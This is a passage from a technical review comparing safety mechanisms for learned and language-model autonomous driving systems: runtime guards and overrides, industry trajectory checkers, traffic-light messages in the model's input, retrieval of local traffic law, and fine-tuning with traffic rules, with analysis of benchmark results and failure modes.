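Task success rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, a gain of 10.6 percentage points that the abstract reports as a relative improvement of 15%, while the driving score stayed almost the same. With the guard, TFv6 had the best combination of the two scores of any learned driver on the benchmark's leaderboard. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact data completed 95.3% of the routes with unfamiliar objects, so most of the remaining failures were avoidable.

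The abstract's 53% reduction in collisions applies only to pedestrians, the category that improved most.

| Collisions with | TFv6, share of routes | With guard, share of routes | Approximate number in 300 runs | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% | 19 → 9 | −53% |
| Static parts of the scene | 15.0% | 7.7% | 45 → 23 | −49% |
| Vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% | 14 → 10 | −29% |

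Vehicle collisions fell the least, from 14 to 10, which could easily be due to chance. The combined drop, from 78 to 42, is more convincing. However, the scores for TFv6 without the guard come from the public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. The model weights were identical, but differences between the two set-ups may have affected the results.

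The guard reduced collisions mainly by slowing the car. The share of routes with a violation for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and the share that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score undervalues the guard because it treats a stalled route like a collision. This is a fair criticism, since arriving late is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. They also claim that the guard stays inactive when the driver is right, but this is overstated. On Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, the guard lowered TFv6's success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed. When a driver rarely makes mistakes, most of a guard's interventions are likely to be unnecessary.

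In one scene, TFv6 drove towards a wall painted to look like an open road, and the guard stopped the car because the radar registered a solid object. But the guard's red-light rule relies entirely on TFv6's own map and detections, so if TFv6 misses a light, the guard will probably miss it too. SafeAuto uses a separate detector, so its checker could detect a light that the driving model missed.

### What developers run beside a learned driver

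Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate program in the car that checks the trajectories that the driving model proposes. The model also outputs objects, their properties and the road layout in a structured form, which makes this check easier. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the checker tests every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop". The checker itself uses AI, so it can presumably make mistakes. Waymo doesn't explain what the car does when the checker rejects a trajectory.

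Waymo also has a vision-language model that provides hints about unusual scenes but doesn't drive the car. For example, it can suggest another route when a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate.

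NVIDIA's approach looks more like replacement. NVIDIA's (2025) diagram of its safety system, Halos, shows the car's controls receiving either a validated plan from the learned driver or a fallback plan. It also includes a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. In 2026, NVIDIA described rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking as guardrails for AI. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes a similar pairing in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a conventional safety system runs in parallel with the learned one, and recommends the same arrangement for the Alpamayo models. It should suit them, because Alpamayo-1.5 often failed to brake for obstacles in tests by Cercola and colleagues.

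Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed the safe-distance formula at Mobileye, which keeps their safety model as fixed logic and argues that a system doesn't need to learn such principles. Mobileye is also developing a slower layer for understanding context. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes this layer as separate from fast, safety-critical decisions.

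None of the three companies describes returning a rejected plan to a language model with a written correction. Their public accounts are brief and partly promotional, so they may do it without saying so. But all three keep the safety check separate from slow reasoning in language, which leaves little time to query the model again before the car has to act.

### Speed, guarantees and the model's intent

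The slower the correction, the larger the gap required by the safe-distance formula. If the rear car in the earlier example holds its speed until it responds, it needs a gap of 45.9 m with a response time of 0.5 s. Waiting 1.36 s for one answer from DriveLM increases the gap to about 63 m, and waiting 2.72 s for two answers increases it to about 90 m. SanDRA's check would add less than a metre.

Masking still has to wait for the model's first answer. SanDRA's simulated car made a decision every 0.2 seconds, far faster than GPT-4o can answer, so the simulator must have paused while the model answered. An override doesn't have to wait, because the guard can restrict each command just before it reaches the vehicle. A similar guard could brake while a language model was still generating its answer. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report no run time for their guard, but the calculation is simple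 and doesn't need another model.

Only SanDRA includes an argument that the car stays safe indefinitely, and that argument depends more on the fail-safe trajectory than on masking. Masking is only as good as the test it applies, as GuardAD's masking version showed. The guard's rules ensure that the car can stop for a hazard it has detected, but they don't account for a car approaching from behind. Re-querying alone provides no guarantee. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that most published work on learned drivers still offers better test results rather than formal guarantees.

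Masking preserves much of the model's plan because the car executes one of the model's own choices, but the third choice can still defeat the purpose of the first. In SanDRA's junction example, the user wanted to go faster and the car slowed down. The guard keeps the command as close as possible to the original, but even a small change can end a manoeuvre. In one test, TFv6 planned to drive into the oncoming lane. The guard, which can block a bad path but can't suggest a better one, found no acceptable way to continue, and the car stayed stopped until it ran out of time.

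Overrides go back to the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such designs usually protect the vehicle without checking whether it can still complete its journey. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds that checks on distances and speeds aren't designed to detect when a driving model has misunderstood an instruction or hallucinated part of the scene. For example, if the passenger asks for a right turn and the model turns left onto a clear road, a guard that checks only distances and speeds would not intervene.

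Asking again could help with such misunderstandings if another check detects them. It doesn't have to delay braking either, because the car can start slowing down before it queries the model again. Slowing down also gives the model more time to answer.

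## Putting the rules in the input or in the training

All the safeguards described so far act after the model proposes an action. Developers can also reduce the number of bad proposals that need correcting, for example by stating in the model's input that a light is red or by training the model to obey red lights.

### TLS-Assist: telling the model about the light

Driving language models often miss small objects such as traffic lights. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues, 2025) presents TLS-Assist, which runs separate detectors for lights and signs and adds what they find to the model's text input. A red light, for example, adds the message "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!" The method doesn't need a second query to the model, and the two detectors together take about 26 ms.

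If several lights are visible, TLS-Assist reports the colour that most of them show, or red if there is a tie. This method needs no detailed map, but the reported colour can be wrong for the car's lane. If the car is waiting at a red arrow in a turning lane and the two lanes beside it have green, the model receives the message "Green signal, get ready and go ahead."

To prevent flickering, TLS-Assist combines the current frame with the two before it. Each colour c gets the score

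W(c) = S(c) × (total weight of the frames showing c),

where the frames have weights of 3, 2 and 1, from newest to oldest. S is 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection. If the detector wrongly reports green after two red frames, green scores 2 × 3 = 6 and red scores 3 × (2 + 1) = 9, so the message stays red. But a false red after two green frames also wins by 9 to 6, so the filter stops isolated false greens and lets isolated false reds through. That is the safer way round, although it could make the car brake for nothing. Yellow is handled less well. In the first yellow frame after green it loses by 3 to 6, so the model is still receiving "go ahead" as the light changes.

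### What the messages changed

Schmidt and colleagues tested TLS-Assist in closed loop on LangAuto, a CARLA benchmark with spoken-style directions. They used two driving language models, LMDrive and its extension BEVDriver. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision or violation.

| Model and messages | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score | Red-light violations | Stop-sign violations |
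|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, none | 40.4 | 52.8% | 0.79 | 5.86 | 0.37 |
| LMDrive, lights | 46.1 | 56.0% | 0.82 | 5.11 | 0.36 |
| LMDrive, signs | 43.4 | 54.9% | 0.80 | 5.78 | 0.07 |
| LMDrive, both | 42.6 | 54.6% | 0.80 | 4.22 | 0.07 |
| BEVDriver, none | 44.7 | 49.7% | 0.90 | 3.74 | 0.74 |
| BEVDriver, lights | 48.7 | 55.3% | 0.88 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| BEVDriver, signs | 46.4 | 53.6% | 0.87 | 3.46 | 0.53 |
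| BEVDriver, both | 48.1 | 57.1% | 0.86 | 1.65 | 0.49 |

(The paper reports the violations as averages without a unit, so only their ratios are informative.)

The messages raised the driving score in every version. The largest gain, 14% for LMDrive, came from the light messages alone, while the complete system gained only 5%. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of message interfere with each other. But LMDrive ran the fewest red lights when it received both, so the other messages can't have kept it from using the light messages. The lower driving score may be noise, since each result is an average of three runs with no spread reported, and LMDrive's performance is known to vary with the graphics card.

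On CARLA test images, the light detector was almost perfect, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 0.999. Yet with both kinds of message, 72% of LMDrive's red-light violations and 44% of BEVDriver's remained. TLS-Assist may sometimes have picked the wrong light, but LMDrive probably often received the right message and drove on anyway. A later check could catch those violations, because the red light is already a known fact.

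BEVDriver's infraction score fell from 0.90 to 0.86 with both kinds of message, even though it ran fewer red lights. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the car driving further, which gave it more opportunities for infractions. But it completed only about 15% more of the route, which at an unchanged rate of infractions would lower the score only to about 0.89. Stop-sign violations, route deviations and timeouts also fell, so another kind of infraction must have become more frequent, most likely collisions, which the paper's breakdown leaves out. The green message could be partly responsible, because it tells the car to go ahead whether or not the junction is clear. If so, the car needs a collision check more with TLS-Assist than without it.

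### DriveReg: looking up the local law

A driving model that detects a red light also needs information about what the local law allows there. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveReg, a system that looks up the relevant rules. GPT-4o describes the camera images and writes a search query, and a search program returns the five best-matching sentences from local laws, driving manuals and similar documents. GPT-4o then judges each action on a short list, such as turning left while slowing down. DriveReg returns every action that is both lawful and safe, where "safe" means that it also follows advice that isn't legally binding. For example, accelerating towards an empty pedestrian crossing is lawful but not safe.

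So the retrieved rules go to a judge rather than a driving model. This resembles SanDRA's masking, except that a language model replaces the formal verification and the actions that pass are not ranked.

Cai and colleagues tested DriveReg on 360 hypothetical text scenarios, 120 each for Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore, and on 140 real scenes with camera images. Twenty of the text scenarios for each city are hard cases, which involve region-specific rules or at least three rules at once. The table shows the share of actions that each system correctly judged as lawful or unlawful.

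| Scenarios | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with retrieved rules | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Text, hard | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Images, Boston | 86% | – | 94% |
| Images, Los Angeles | 91% | – | 95% |
| Images, Singapore | 84% | – | 91% |

The rules account for 9 of the 13 points gained in the hard cases, but only 2 of the 7 gained in ordinary cases. The rest came from DriveReg's step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. These might have helped without the rules too, but Cai and colleagues don't report that combination.

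The rules can also prevent false alarms. An earlier version of *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from Massachusetts. Without the retrieved rules, GPT-4o judged it illegal to turn left on red from a one-way street onto another one-way street, or to pass a stopped school bus on a divided road. The retrieved rules allow both. A checker that made these mistakes would delay the car unnecessarily.

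Looking up the law doesn't help if the description of the scene is wrong. DriveReg was less accurate on images, where GPT-4o has to find the facts itself, than on text scenarios, which supply them. Some of its failures came from mistaking solid lane lines for broken ones. For safety judgements on real scenes, adding the retrieved rules left accuracy at 93% in Los Angeles and raised it only from 91% to 92% in Boston, but from 89% to 93% in Singapore.

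Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car on public roads while a human drove. They describe it as reliable but give no error rate. DriveReg took about 2 s to judge the actions with explanations and 1 s without. These times apparently exclude the image description and the search. Cai and colleagues don't report how accurate the faster version is, which matters because the reasoning it omits seems to have contributed much of the accuracy.

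### When the input and the checker share a detector

A better input prevents errors that come from missing a light or not knowing a rule. A later check is needed when the model has the right information and still chooses a bad action. A car could use both, but the check adds less if it relies on the same detector as the input.

Suppose a car approaches 1,000 red lights and the detector misses 100 of them. The model runs 5% of the 900 lights reported in its input and 20% of the 100 missed ones (these rates are invented), which makes 45 + 20 = 65 violations. For simplicity, assume that every action the checker flags is corrected.

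| Checker | Violations left if the detector misses 100 lights | Violations left if it reports them as green |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 125 |
| Same detector as the input | 20 | 80 |
| Separate detector, also wrong 10% of the time | 6.5 | 12.5 |

A checker that shares the model's detector still catches the 45 cases in which the model ignored a correct message, but none of the 20 in which the detector missed the light. The last column assumes that a false "go ahead" leads the model to run 80 of the 100 lights. A checker with the same detector approves all 80. The last row assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, which is optimistic because detectors that use the same camera will often fail in the same glare. The true figure would therefore lie between the last two rows.

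In SafeAuto, Zhang and colleagues use the same detected facts to find similar scenes for the model's prompt and to check its answer, so one detection error can affect both. If the detector misses a red light, the prompt may include examples of cars driving on, and the check won't apply the red-light rule. DriveReg likewise uses one description of the scene to search for rules and to judge the action. If GPT-4o misidentifies a solid line as broken, DriveReg may retrieve the rule for broken lines and approve an illegal lane change, with a legal citation that makes the mistake look well founded.

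A second source of information would help more than a second copy of the detector. For instance, a map of traffic light locations would let the checker slow the car down when the map shows a light ahead but the detector finds none.

### Training the model on the rules

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules into the training instead. Its 2-billion-parameter model outputs throttle and steering values. The model first learned to imitate a rule-based driver on about 20,000 CARLA images, then went through reinforcement learning with three checks based on the UK Highway Code: safe speed, safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

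For each image, the training program samples four actions, predicts the car's motion under each, and applies the checks. A second, unchanged vision-language model supplies the facts about the scene. The reward is

R = (p − v)/n + 0.05p/n − ‖a − a*‖²,

where n is the number of rules that apply, p and v are the numbers obeyed and violated, a is the sampled action and a* is the imitated driver's action. If one rule applies, obeying it instead of breaking it raises the reward by 2.05. Departing from the driver's throttle value costs at most 1, so the rule can outweigh the example.

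On about 3,600 held-out images, the overall rule pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Converting the paper's scores for each rule into pass rates gives more detail.

| Rule | After imitation only | After rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 96% | 100% |
| Safe following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Giving way | 0% | 100% |

Before rule training, the model never slowed when it had to give way, which the overall rate of 92.9% hides. Following distance hardly improved.

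The model was trained and tested with the same three rule checks, the same predictions of the car's motion and the same kind of scene facts. Testing on new images showed that the model didn't just memorise its training scenes, but it can't reveal a flaw in the checks. If the vision-language model misses a child at the kerb, the give-way rule stays inactive, so the driving model gets no reward for slowing in training and the test doesn't count the failure.

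The results may already contain an example of this. The largest improvement in safe speed was on icy roads, from 43.6% to 100%, yet Dagda and colleagues describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather. The "ice" may have been wet tarmac that the vision-language model misread, in which case the model learned to slow down because of a labelling error. CARLA records the true state of the road, so grading with that data would show whether the roads were icy.

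The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The imitation-only model was weak, with an average throttle error of 47% of the full range, which fell to 19% after rule training. The reward also penalises departing from the imitated driver, so some of the better rule-following may come from better imitation. Dagda and colleagues removed the rules from the reward one at a time but never all three together. Give-way violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the give-way rule, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. All three rules favour slowing down, so the model may have learned general caution. The best version did brake more and accelerate less than the other two, and the reward includes nothing for reaching the destination.

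No result shows whether a wrapper still helps after a model has been trained on the rules. Dagda and colleagues did not test a wrapper, and their evaluation was open-loop. The closest evidence comes from SafeAuto, whose check still removed some violations after fine-tuning, but that model was trained on examples of driving rather than on the rules themselves.

A wrapper would probably help less. If we count rule violations as unsafe actions and use the made-up rates from the first section (d = 0.8, c = 0.7, f = 0.1 and h = 0.05), a wrapper would cut a violation rate of 7.1% by about half, to 3.6%, and a rate of 2.4% by about a third, to 1.5%. The following-distance rule is the obvious one to try a wrapper on, since about 10% of the actions it applied to still broke it.

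### Crossing a border or replacing the model

| Approach | When the law changes | When the driving model is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| TLS-Assist | New messages, and a retrained detector if signs or lights look different | A text input that the new model acts on, and new tests |
| DriveReg | New documents and new test scenarios | A way to connect the new model to DriveReg's list of actions |
| Rule training | New formulas and another round of training | The whole training again |

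TLS-Assist would need more work before it could be used across national borders. It recognises only five signs: stop, yield, and speed limits of 30, 60 and 90 km/h. It doesn't recognise the sign for 50 km/h, the usual limit in German towns. Its sign detector was also trained on icons pasted into simulated scenes, so it would need training on real signs.

DriveReg is the easiest to move to a place with different traffic laws, because changing its documents requires no training. Its language model also seems replaceable. On the hard text scenarios, four other models judged lawfulness correctly 81–88% of the time without the retrieved rules and 92–96% with them. New documents may not be enough, though. In one example, DriveReg correctly rejects a right turn on red in Singapore, although the same turn is often legal in the United States. Traffic in Singapore keeps left, so a right turn there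 crosses the oncoming lanes, and the system has to infer that from the scene as well as from the law. Outside California, SafeAuto would need new formulas, new weights and probably a new detector.

Rule training takes less computing power than it sounds. Dagda and colleagues used a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. For the imitation stage, they trained small add-on layers instead of changing the whole language model, so a developer could perhaps keep one set of layers for each country and switch at the border. Most of the effort would be the human work of turning each country's law into formulas and testing the result. Dagda and colleagues chose their predicates by hand for just three checks and left other countries' rules to future work.
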